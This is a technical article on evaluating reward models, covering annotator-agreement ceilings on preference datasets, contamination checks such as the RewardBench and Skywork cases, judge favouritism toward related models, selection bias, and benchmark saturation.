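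An agreement figure should compare two people from the same pool, as a re-annotation of HH-RLHF does. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. Two of them judged each of 720 pairs, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. The annotators compared the responses on "quality", which the researchers deliberately left undefined, and could say they had no preference.

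The two annotators gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. One answer in five was "no preference", and agreement rises to 81% if that counts as compatible with any answer. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalise opposite choices more heavily, was 0.40.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how often the annotators would have agreed if they had been forced to choose, as the original crowdworkers were. They picked opposite responses on 19% of pairs. On 22%, exactly one of them had no preference, and the overall share of no-preference answers implies that neither had one on about 9%. They picked the same response on the other 50%. If undecided annotators had chosen at random, the two would have matched on half of the 31% of pairs where at least one was undecided, for a total of about 66%, close to Anthropic's 63%. When both had a preference, they agreed on 50 of every 69 pairs, or 72%. Much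 of the noise in forced choices may therefore come from people who have no preference.

The ceiling depends on the responses being compared as well as on the annotators. Gooding and Mansoor report that OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons, where both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the easiest, where one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. A set built from a newer model's closely matched responses will tend to have a lower ceiling than an older set, so each batch in a dataset needs its own estimate.

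| Labels | Agreement, also the lower end of the ceiling | Upper end of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, researchers against crowdworkers (illustration only) | 63% | 75.5% |
| OpenAI summaries, hardest pairs | 65% | 77% |
| HH-RLHF re-annotation, with coin tosses for the undecided | 66% | 78% |
| OpenAI summaries, all annotators | 72% | 83% |
| InstructGPT training labels | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| OpenAI summaries, easiest pairs | 80% | 89% |

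### What judges scored on the older sets in 2024

In the "Prior Sets" section of RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues scored judges on older preference datasets. The table below gives some of the results, in percent. The first row shows their top-ranked model, a reward model built on Mistral 7B. They kept only the SHP pairs with a wide gap in votes, which are easier to judge.

| Judge | HH-RLHF helpful | SHP | OpenAI summaries | MT-Bench, human labels | MT-Bench, GPT-4 labels |
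|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-instruct-Unified | 70.3 | 64.3 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 68.1 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 66.7 | 66.4 | 64.2 | 72.5 | 84.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 72.0 | 80.9 | 60.5 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b | 75.7 | 63.1 | 58.1 | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57.8 | 64.1 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 50.1 |

A judge's score on test pairs it hasn't seen before also sets a minimum for the ceiling, since the best possible judge would do at least as well. The highest score on the HH-RLHF helpfulness data is 75.7%, with a margin of error of about one point on 6,192 test pairs. It came from a small model whose name suggests that it trained on HH-RLHF. The highest score in the full list on OpenAI's summaries is 76.7%. Unless these models had seen the test pairs, both ceilings are well above the 60–70% that Lambert and colleagues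 mention.

The small model leads on HH-RLHF, but on the other sets it scores lower than most of the judges in the table. It probably learned what HH-RLHF's crowdworkers liked, which helps it match their labels but is weak evidence of how it would judge for other people.

The two MT-Bench columns show how much a score depends on who supplied the labels. The first-listed model matches 68.6% of human labels but 79.4% of GPT-4's. One likely reason is that a single model labels more consistently than a group of people, which raises the highest possible score. But consistent labels only help a judge whose preferences resemble the labeller's, and Claude 3 Haiku does much worse on GPT-4's labels than on human ones.

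All these scores date from 2024, so measuring how close a current judge is to the ceiling requires running it on the same sets.

### Narrowing the range

To find out where a set lies between the two ends of the range, users need to know how the votes split on individual pairs. Two labels per pair give the average agreement. A third adds nothing, because three people split two to one with probability 3p(1 − p), which is always 1.5 times the probability that two people disagree. A fourth label helps because the share of pairs that split two against two differs between the ends. If average agreement is 72.6%, that share is 21% at the lower end and 11% at the upper end. With 400 pairs the margin of error is at most four points, so 1,600 judgements are enough to tell the two ends apart.

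The figures for OpenAI's summaries allow a rough version of this test. Gooding and Mansoor report that using the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%. If the 77% is agreement between the vote and a fourth person, the ceiling would be close to its maximum of 83%, because that agreement would be 72% with the ceiling at the lower end of its range and 78% with it at the upper end.

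Some datasets already have several labels per comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM) to estimate how the labels split on each comparison. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the average of several annotators' labels is an unbiased estimate of p, with variance inversely proportional to the number of annotators.

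The ceiling depends on the share of people who prefer the more popular response in each pair, and a small number of votes tends to overstate that share. If people overall are evenly divided on a pair, three of them will still vote 2–1 or 3–0, so the apparent majority share averages 75%. A dataset made up entirely of such pairs would appear to have a ceiling of 75%, when its true ceiling is 50%.

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) measured how much correcting this bias matters on GoEmotions, a collection of texts labeled for emotion by an average of 3.4 annotators each. With seven emotion categories, the estimated ceiling ranged from 61% to 74% depending on the statistical method, so Inoshita reports ranges. Inoshita also uses half of each text's annotators to estimate the ceiling and the other half to score the model, so that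 a chance majority can't affect both figures. The same precautions apply to preference pairs, even though they have only two possible labels.

The ceiling also depends on how the test defines the right answer. If each label is the majority vote of three people, the upper end for InstructGPT rises from 83.6% to 92.8%. The lower end stays the same, because when people are evenly divided, either answer is still equally likely to win the vote.

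### What the disagreement means

The formula treats all disagreement alike, but researchers differ over its causes, and the cause determines what a ceiling actually limits.

Wang and colleagues treat people's choices as a noisy record of an underlying truth. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that, on about a quarter of the training pairs, the models on average scored the rejected response higher. They then ranked the validation pairs by how strongly the models supported the label and compared the labels with GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels on the 500 pairs with the strongest support, but only 16.4% on the 500 with the weakest.

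If all disagreement is error, a judge's true accuracy can exceed the ceiling on its score. Suppose that annotators err at random on 16.4% of pairs. A judge that is always right then scores 83.6%, and one that scores 72% is actually right on (0.72 − 0.164)/(1 − 2 × 0.164) = 83% of pairs. Correcting the labels would raise the ceiling to 100%. OpenAI's summaries offer some support for this reading, because agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have exposed mistakes, but some researchers may also have deferred to others.

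Labelling error can't explain all the disagreement with HH-RLHF's labels. Where the ten models had almost no preference, GPT-4 matched 54.4% of labels. In one such pair, a user wants help with a running routine, and both responses ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind. When Wang and colleagues trained models only on pairs between the 20th and 40th percentiles of support, accuracy was about 50%. These results suggest that HH-RLHF contains a mixture of clear, doubtful and mislabelled pairs, so it is unlikely to be at the upper end, where every pair has the same split.

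People may also disagree because they legitimately want different things. If two equally large groups of annotators agree on half of the pairs and take opposite sides on the rest, a judge that gives everyone the same answer on each pair can score at most 75%, however carefully the annotators work. If the judge were given the group that supplied each label, it could score 100%.

Even without annotator names, a judge trained on HH-RLHF could learn to recognise the few prolific workers by how they wrote the user's side of the conversation, and learn their preferences. It might then score above a ceiling that assumes the annotator is unknown.

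Ghafouri and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that some labels reflect no settled preference. In PRISM, a dataset in which some people had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, they found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed 57% of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion and 32% to people forming a preference on the spot. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common such labels are overall.

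Dsouza and Kovatchev's data suggest that the problem also affects HH-RLHF. Their annotators chose between paired responses and later rated each response separately from 1 to 5. The preference implied by these ratings matched the same person's direct choice in 60% of cases, barely more than the 59% agreement between two different people. However, people contradicted themselves outright less often (12% of cases) than they contradicted each other (19%). The pairs that caused large disagreements also changed with the format, so few of them were inherently ambiguous.

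If people have no settled preference about a pair, the ceiling is still numerically correct, because the judge can't predict a label that varies, whether between people or from day to day. But adding annotators or identifying them won't reveal a preference that doesn't exist. It is better to drop such pairs, which raises the ceiling for the rest. In the re-annotation, leaving out pairs with a "no preference" answer raises agreement from an estimated 66% to 72%, and the upper end of the ceiling from 78% to 83%.

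Inconsistency can also distort what a high score means. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. If undecided annotators lean in one direction, a judge gains accuracy by learning to lean the same way, which raises the measured ceiling without any improvement in the labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which is worth recording. They accept this for preferences that people form on the spot, but not for cases where there is nothing to have a preference about. Another objection is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces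 better reward models.

Some of this dispute can be tested. Asking the same people again shows how much of the disagreement comes from unstable answers. Asking annotators to explain their choices to each other helps to separate mistakes from differences in taste. With more labels, statistical tests can help too. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers ranked four AI-generated designs for each prompt. The researchers measured how similar the rankings were, how large the majorities were, and how often majorities formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. On every criterion, at least two of the three measures ruled out random rating. The researchers put the ceiling for matching one designer at 74.1%. A small model trained on their data reached 61.1%, so it still had room to improve. Nobody can run these tests on HH-RLHF's original labels,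 because each comparison has only two responses and one label.

### When a score is above the ceiling

A judge can beat the true ceiling only by luck, so a score above the estimated ceiling suggests a fault in the estimate or the test. Inoshita treats such a score as a warning with three possible causes: the estimated ceiling is too low, the test labels have leaked, or the ceiling and the score refer to different kinds of label.

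Comparing a judge's score with the highest score the labels allow means accounting for sampling error in both numbers. Based on InstructGPT's agreement figure, the highest possible score could be up to 84.7%. A judge tested on 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of two points, so it would need to score about 87% to be clearly above that limit.

Users should first check whether the test labels are majority votes, which have a higher ceiling than single labels. They should then check whether the agreement figure comes from the same annotators and equally difficult pairs, and whether the judge could have recognised individual annotators. If none of this explains the score, they should suspect leakage. A score of 78% on labels like InstructGPT's would not be suspicious, but it also wouldn't show how much room is left for improvement, which can only be measured by collecting the extra labels.

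## Testing whether the dataset has leaked into training

Anyone who can download a frozen dataset can also train on it. If a judge has trained on part of a reference set, its score rises by the fraction of pairs it has seen multiplied by its extra accuracy on them. Suppose a judge is right on 75% of unfamiliar pairs and 95% of pairs it has trained on. If a fifth of the set was in its training data, it scores 79%, and the extra four points look like progress over the previous generation.

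Copying is the most obvious way for a dataset to leak, but there are three others. Prompts can reach a training set through text that another model generated, a judge can be related to the model that wrote the responses, and developers can pick the best of many judges by their scores on the same dataset.

### Pairs copied into training data

Anthropic published HH-RLHF partly so that others could train on it, and developers had used it to train more than 200 models by the time of Chehbouni and colleagues' audit in 2024. It is also part of larger collections whose names don't show that they contain it. Preference 700K, a collection of about 700,000 pairs from eight sources, includes HH-RLHF, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* used Preference 700K in turn. To find out whether a judge has trained on HH-RLHF, an auditor may have to trace the judge's training data back through several such collections.

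HH-RLHF has separate training and test files, but the same crowdworkers labelled both. A judge trained only on the training file therefore still has a test score that isn't comparable with that of a judge that never saw either file. An experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests how much a shared source can help. The team trained a separate reward model on each of several dozen public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, scored 69.4% on the human-vote part of PPE, which comes from the same site. That was the highest score on that test in the comparison, yet the model's average over seven benchmarks was 61.7%, almost eight points below the best dataset's average. Some votes may appear in both collections, but a model could gain this advantage without seeing any test pairs.

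Users should record whether each judge has trained on the test pairs, on other pairs from the same source, or on neither. If a judge trained on the same source scores higher than one with no exposure, the difference is only weak evidence of general progress.

### How RewardBench prompts reached a leading model

In autumn 2024, a reward model from the company Skywork AI took first place on RewardBench. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) say they trained it on about 80,000 pairs selected from public datasets. Their larger model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 93.8%, compared with 92.7% for the next-best model from another developer.

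Almost three quarters of the pairs came from Magpie, a method in which a chat model generates its own prompts. The model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, so it writes something a user might ask and then answers it. A reward model called ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected responses. Since no person writes the prompts, a benchmark's prompts shouldn't appear among them.

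Nathan Lambert, who led the work on RewardBench, found that prompts from the benchmark had leaked into Skywork's training data. He published his script and results as *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The script takes every n-gram of 7 to 13 consecutive words in a RewardBench prompt and searches for it in the opening prompts of Skywork's training pairs. One shared n-gram counts as a match.

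The script reported matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, or 23% of the set. This is an upper limit, because the script searches Skywork's six sources separately and counts a prompt once for each source it matches. Of the 673, 233 were maths problems and 297 were programming tasks. Some matches were long and unmistakable, such as a request to play a version of Twenty Questions about the user's personality.

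Most of the matching training prompts were in Magpie Ultra, which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had generated. Lambert thinks Meta probably trained Llama on some of these prompts, though he says tracing the exact origin of each needs more work. Some of RewardBench's prompts came from an older test, LLMBar, which had drawn them from popular training sets such as Alpaca. If he is right, the overlap could have arisen without anyone copying RewardBench, because the benchmark and Llama both got the prompts from older public data, and Llama reproduced them when prompted to generate a user's message.

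Lambert flagged the affected models on the leaderboard. Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and released the remaining 77,000 pairs as version 0.2. They left in 445 training prompts, scattered across the other sources, that overlap with RewardBench.

They then retrained both models on version 0.2. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, the new scores should have been lower, but the smaller model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger model's from 93.8% to 94.3%. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference.

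A likely reason is that the training pairs shared only their prompts with RewardBench. Their responses were different, and ArmoRM had chosen between them, so the models had not seen RewardBench's answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs may have reflected different preferences from RewardBench's. Evidence from Preference 700K supports this explanation. It matches more RewardBench prompts than Skywork's original data (800), but the two models that Liu and colleagues trained on it scored only 86.9% and 88.1%.

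Retraining the reward model cannot remove a leak that came from its base model. The smaller Skywork model is built on Llama 3.1, so if Meta trained Llama on RewardBench's prompts, both versions of the reward model inherited that exposure. Changes of half a point could also arise by chance, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from the overlap but not a slight one.

### What n-gram matching misses

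Changing a single word can hide a short prompt from a search for matching runs of words. Every seven-word run in a 13-word prompt includes the seventh word, so replacing that word leaves no seven-word run to match. A full paraphrase or a translation hides a prompt of any length.

Searching for longer runs of matching words misses more leaked prompts, since a 12-word prompt can never match on 13 words, while searching for shorter runs produces more false positives from stock phrases. Even with 13-word runs, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that about 23% of flagged samples were false positives.

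*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) adds that n-gram matching can miss multiple-choice questions if someone shuffles the answer options or writes "a." instead of "A)". A long question still matches on its own wording, whatever happens to the options, so shuffling is a bigger problem for short questions with long options. The word counter in Lambert's script ignores punctuation and single letters by default, so changing the option labels wouldn't affect the matching.

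Lambert's script compares only prompts, which was enough to discover the overlap. An auditor also needs to compare the responses, because a shared prompt may not reveal the answer, while a training pair with the same two responses and the same label does. Any such comparison requires access to the training data, which developers often keep private.

### Judges related to the model that wrote the responses

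A judge can have an unfair advantage even if it has seen none of the reference set. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that score a "student" model trained on output from the judge itself or a closely related model. The student picks up the style of the model it learned from, and the judge gives that style higher scores.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B (the teachers) each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models (the students) on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students against one another. To measure a teacher's bias towards its own student, the researchers compared the win rate it gave that student with the average of the rates that it and a second teacher gave the same student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the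 average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score for a pair of teachers is the mean of the excess each gives its own student.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with one student model and 27.9% with the other. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, but those two judges may still be biased. The score compares judges with each other, so two judges that favour the same style would also get a score near zero.

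Favouritism weakened as the relationship became more distant. In the tests with GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when different models from the same series judged, and to 2.8% with models from an older series. Favouritism was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as maths. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether it recognises the author won't reveal the problem. Having another model rewrite the responses to remove stylistic traits lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

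Li and colleagues mostly measured win rates on new responses, but the same bias can affect accuracy on a frozen set. They also tested for it on human-labeled pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They defined "error bias" as the rate at which the judge wrongly picks the related response minus the rate at which it wrongly rejects that response. With GPT-4 as the target, the error bias was 17.8 points.

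Suppose a judge wrongly picks a related model's response in 30% of the pairs where people preferred the other response, and wrongly rejects it in 12% of the pairs where people preferred it. The error bias is then 18 points. The judge scores 84.4% if people preferred the related model's response in 80% of pairs, but 73.6% if they preferred it in only 20%. Replacing a judge with an equally good one from another model family could therefore change the score by several points.

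To check for this, users need to know which model wrote each response. They can then compute the error bias for every judge related to one of those models. In Li and colleagues' test, telling the judge about the bias didn't help (18.3 points), but adjusting its scores using a separate calibration set reduced the bias to 7.3. The calibration pairs must come from outside the reference set, because otherwise the correction would introduce another leak.

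### Choosing the best of many judges

Even if every judge is free of the leaks described so far, choosing among them by their scores on one set inflates the winner's score. If k equally good judges make independent errors on n pairs, the winner's score exceeds their true accuracy by about

m(k) × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true accuracy and m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 50 judges, m is 2.25. With a true accuracy of 72% and 1,000 pairs, the square root is 1.42 percentage points, so the best of the 50 scores about 3.2 points too high.

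| Judges compared | Points added by chance, 1,000 pairs | Points added by chance, 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

In practice, judges tend to get the same pairs wrong, which reduces the gain. A correlation of ρ between their results multiplies the gain by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 lowers it from 3.2 points to 2.3.

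Over time, the number of attempts matters as much as the number of pairs. If a team tried five versions of its judge last year and 50 this year, the reported score rises by about 1.5 points on 1,000 pairs even if no version is better than before. Training checkpoints, prompts for AI judges, and data filters all count as versions if someone looked at the score before deciding what to keep.

Liu and colleagues used RewardBench itself to compare eight loss functions, and five of them scored between 93.3% and 93.8%. With RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, a score in that range has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the winner's lead is weak evidence that its loss function is better. They then filtered their data further and reached 96.8% with the larger model. They didn't release that model at the time, partly because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected a better reward model or overfitting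 to the benchmark.

The remedy is to choose a version on one part of the reference set and report its score on another. With 1,000 pairs split in half, the best of 50 versions would score 4.5 points too high on the half used for choosing, but its score on the other half would be unbiased. If the team tries more versions after seeing that second score, it needs new pairs to get another unbiased score.

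### The Skywork-Reward-V2 case

Skywork's next release, in 2025, raised suspicions that are harder to settle. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million for training. It also trained its flagship, an experimental model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs from the discarded 14 million, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. That model outscored every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks in the comparison, with 97.8% on RewardBench and 96.0% on RM-Bench.

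The team had looked for training data that targeted its reward model's weaknesses. It tested the current model on a "gold" set of human-verified pairs and searched the public pool for pairs similar to those the model got wrong or was unsure about. For each pair the model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar ones. If the model got a pair right but gave the chosen response a probability of only 0.6, the team retrieved four, and at 0.9 it retrieved one. AI judges then labelled the retrieved pairs.

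This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it could amplify a small leak. If the gold set contained benchmark items, the search would gather many similar training pairs, most of which would share no long run of words with the originals. The gold pairs came from public preference data, which human annotators then checked. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the team allowed no overlap between these pairs and the benchmarks.

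Zhilin Wang, the lead author of HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, was sceptical for several reasons. The model improved on every benchmark, even though some of them barely correlate with one another. It did well on JudgeBench, which contains difficult reasoning problems, without reasoning before giving its score. Skywork had not released the training data, so outsiders could not search it for benchmark items.

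He also noticed that models built on Llama 3.1 8B did much better than those built on the newer Qwen3 8B, and suggested that some of the leakage might come from Llama itself. His figures for the gap, 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, match the lead of the flagship model, which had extra training data. The paper's latest version shows smaller gaps, of 10.2 and 6.6 points, between the two models trained on the same 26 million pairs. Llama may already have been trained on the leaked material, or it may simply be a better starting point for a reward model.

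### Wang's perturbation test

Wang did not have the training data, so he or she tested the models' behaviour. JudgeBench has 154 knowledge items taken from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. JudgeBench adds an instruction to each prompt to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK", probably to make the answers easier to extract. Wang deleted this instruction and removed the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still gave its answer, so a judge that relied on the content should have scored about the same.

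The table gives his results in percent. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows how much of each model's lead over guessing (50%) disappeared.

| Reward model | Original items | Altered items | Drop in points | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 flagship, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 45% |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 19% |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 30% |
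| Version 0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 65% |
| Version 0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 60% |

The flagship lost 13.6 points, or 21 items, while the others lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The flagship beat the version trained without the extra pairs on the original items but did worse than it on the altered ones. Wang concludes that the flagship had overfitted to this part of JudgeBench considerably more than the other models. He calls it "possibly (but not definitively)" a case of gaming the benchmarks and says his test isn't perfectly designed.

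Leakage may not be the only explanation for these results. The version 0.1 model lost 5.5 points, even though it came out around the same time as JudgeBench and so probably didn't train on the dataset. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from the edit itself, perhaps because the repeated letters make the answer easier to find. The two oldest models lost a larger share of their lead over guessing than the flagship did, but their leads were so small that these shares are very uncertain.

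The sample is also small. The flagship lost nine points more than its closest sibling, and the margin of error on that difference is at least six points. It would be about ten if, for each model, ten items had also changed from wrong to right and ten more from right to wrong. Only the results for individual items could show whether the difference exceeds the margin of error. Even a real difference would show only that the flagship relied on the template, which it might have learned from other public data with the same wording, without having seen JudgeBench's pairs or labels.

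The latest version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the team's precautions more fully. At first the team removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with the opening prompt of a benchmark item. It later searched for runs of 5 to 13 words in the prompts and both responses, and used a large language model to filter out false matches. According to the paper, none of the newly flagged samples were real contamination. This makes verbatim copying less likely, but the language model checked only samples the word search had flagged, so both steps could have missed paraphrases.

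Wang had also complained that the paper didn't test whether the reward models were useful for training chatbots, but the latest version does. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained with one of the new reward models averaged 40.9 on four chatbot benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained with Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter reward model. The same new reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time on a private set of human preferences, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. A model that had only memorised public benchmarks would be unlikely to do so well. But the tests used the flagship's sibling, which lost only 4.6 points in Wang's test, so the doubts about the flagship remain.

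### What reward models memorise

People who can train their own reward models can measure the effect of exposure directly, using counterfactual memorisation. For each preference pair, this is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the correct choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.60, the pair's counterfactual memorisation is 0.35. The subtraction is needed because a model may score high on a training pair only because the pair is easy.

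Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied this to PRISM and a second human preference dataset called Community. For each dataset, they trained 25 copies of a small reward model, each on a different random subset, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 copies and held out from the other five. They kept each user's pairs together, because otherwise a model could learn a user's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the held-out ones.

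Most pairs turned out to be easy for the models whether or not they had trained on them, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. The researchers identified three patterns:

- The models memorised pairs in which people had a strong preference, although these should be the easiest to judge from general rules. Scoring them with ever more confidence is a safe way to reduce the training loss.
- They memorised features of how the dataset came about. In PRISM, where the responses came from 21 models, the reward models learned which model's style people tended to prefer. In Community, they picked up on users from a particular round of recruitment.
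- They relied too much on simple cues such as length and compliance. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as a short answer that people had preferred to a long one, and went back to the simple cue on new pairs.

The second pattern helps explain why a judge trained only on a dataset's training file can do well on the test file. The two files share users, response models and collection methods, so shortcuts learned from one also work on the other. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on groups of users or response models that are absent from the training data. They cite RewardBench 2, where scores fell markedly after its builders filtered out prompts similar to common training data. But that set is also harder in other ways, so the fall doesn't measure leakage alone.

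Each pair has only five held-out results, so the estimates for individual pairs are noisy. The links between features and memorisation are associations and have not been shown to be causal. The main experiments used a one-billion-parameter model, but a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

Two training runs can give a rough estimate of how much exposure to a reference set would raise a model's accuracy on it. The auditor splits the set in half at random and adds a different half to the training data in each run. Each pair is then in one model's training data but not the other's, so the auditor can compare accuracy with and without exposure. If exposure adds 15 points, a judge trained on a fifth of the set would gain about three points overall. The estimate applies only to models of similar size and training, and the auditor must exclude both models from any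 later comparison.

### Running the tests and reading the results

The cheapest tests should come first, because they can make the expensive ones unnecessary. The table lists them in that order.

| Test | A positive result means | A null result means |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the judge's training datasets and compare its training dates with the reference set's publication date | The judge may have trained on the pairs or on others from the same source | If training ended before publication, it can't have copied the published pairs, but it may know older prompts |
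| Count the versions that developers compared on the set | The winning score is too high by up to the amount in the selection table | Little, unless the developers kept a full record |
| Search the training data for shared runs of words | Text overlaps, and the size of the effect depends on whether responses and labels match too | No verbatim copies, though paraphrases remain possible |
| Compute the error bias for responses by related models | The judge may favour its relatives | No large bias towards the relatives tested |
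| Remove irrelevant features from the items and rescore | The judge relies on those features, whether or not it has seen the items | It doesn't rely on those particular features |
| Train models with and without the pairs | Exposure would raise the score by about the measured amount | Exposure has little effect on that kind of model |

If the word search finds matches, the next step is to compare the judge's accuracy on matching and non-matching items. A higher score on the matching items doesn't prove leakage, because they may be easier. An older judge that can't have seen the set provides a control. Suppose the new judge scores 90% on matching items and 80% on the rest, while the older judge scores 84% and 79%. The new judge's gap is five points wider, so leakage could account for about five points of its score on the matching items. If those items make up a fifth of the set, its overall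 score would be about one point too high.

A perturbation test needs the same kind of control and more items than Wang had. If an edit changes 50 of a judge's 1,000 verdicts, the margin of error on the change in accuracy is about 1.4 points, so a null result on 1,000 pairs would rule out a large effect. Auditors should choose the edits before seeing any scores, since trying many edits and reporting the largest drop is another form of selection. They should also have people confirm that the edits don't change which response is better.

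Auditors who find leaked items should remove them for every judge in the comparison, even those that never saw them, and recompute the old scores on the remaining items. Removing them only for the exposed judge would mean the two generations were scored on different items. If a developer won't disclose the training data, null results from the other tests can't establish that a judge is uncontaminated, so a rise in its score on the public set needs support from pairs the developer could not have seen, such as a private reference set.

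## Testing whether the score still separates good reward models from bad ones

A dataset with sound labels and no leaks can still be useless for comparing judges if the best ones all get nearly the same score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a systematic study of saturation, measures it by comparing the gaps between leading models' scores with sampling error, so a dataset can be saturated at 70% as well as at 99%.

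### Why scores stop rising

Reward models' scores on a dataset of human choices level off near the limit set by label noise, and collecting more labels per pair can raise that limit. If the dataset has checkable answers instead, the limit is close to 100%, and only harder items can help separate models that reach it.

Scores can also stall well below both limits if the leading judges share a weakness. When *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, the five best judging set-ups each matched between 67.1% and 68.6% of its human votes. In 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reported 70.6% for a model built on Qwen3 8B and 79.8% for its flagship. Leakage may explain some of the flagship's lead, but if much of it is genuine, the judges caused the 2024 plateau, which could easily have been mistaken for a limit set by the labels.

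To find the cause of a plateau, users can take the pairs that leading judge models from different developers all get wrong and have several people label them again without seeing the old labels.

| What the new annotators do | Cause of the plateau | What would make room |
|---|---|---|
| Split, or lean towards the judges' choice without finding an error in the label | Label ceiling | More labels per pair |
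| Side with the judges and point to a factual error in the label | Faulty labels | Corrected labels |
| Side with the old label | A weakness the judges share | Nothing, because the set still has room |

Reading the pairs a reward model gets wrong is quick when its score is near 100%. An error rate of 2.2% on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs leaves about 66 to read. A noisy dataset may leave hundreds, but a random sample of them is enough.

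### How RewardBench filled up

Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs in which one response was better for a reason that people could verify, and wrote that a good reward model should get such pairs right every time. They built four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets a strong model's answer against a much weaker one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo against the small model Alpaca 7B.
- Chat Hard (456 pairs) has closer contests and trick questions, where the worse response may look polished but answer a slightly different prompt.
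- Safety (740 pairs) tests whether a judge prefers refusals to dangerous answers, and also whether it prefers an answer when a harmless question merely contains an alarming word.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct programs and maths solutions against faulty ones.

The best models were close to the maximum score on Chat from the start. The five top-ranked models in the 2024 paper scored between 96.9% and 99.4% on it, but between 57.2% and 76.8% on Chat Hard. In the Safety section, a bad judge that always prefers a refusal still gets 490 of the 740 pairs right, or 66%.

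ArmoRM had the best overall score, 89.0%. Skywork's first release reached 93.8% that autumn, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM reached 95.1%, and by mid-2025 Skywork's second flagship had 97.8%. These scores don't all use the same formula. The 2024 formula included the Prior Sets section at half weight, but the later scores almost certainly leave it out. Under the 2024 formula, a model with perfect marks on the four new sections and 75% on Prior Sets would get only 97.2%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists ArmoRM at 90.4%, so about a point of the apparent climb comes from the change in formula.

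The leaders also moved closer together. In the 2024 paper, first place led fifth by 7.6 points. Among the older judges listed in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the gap was 1.2 points, about the margin of error for the difference between two such scores. Including Skywork's two best new models widened it to 3.5 points. By this measure, RewardBench became less saturated in 2025. However, sampling error can't show whether the wider gap came from better judging, and outsiders suspect that Skywork's flagship was contaminated.

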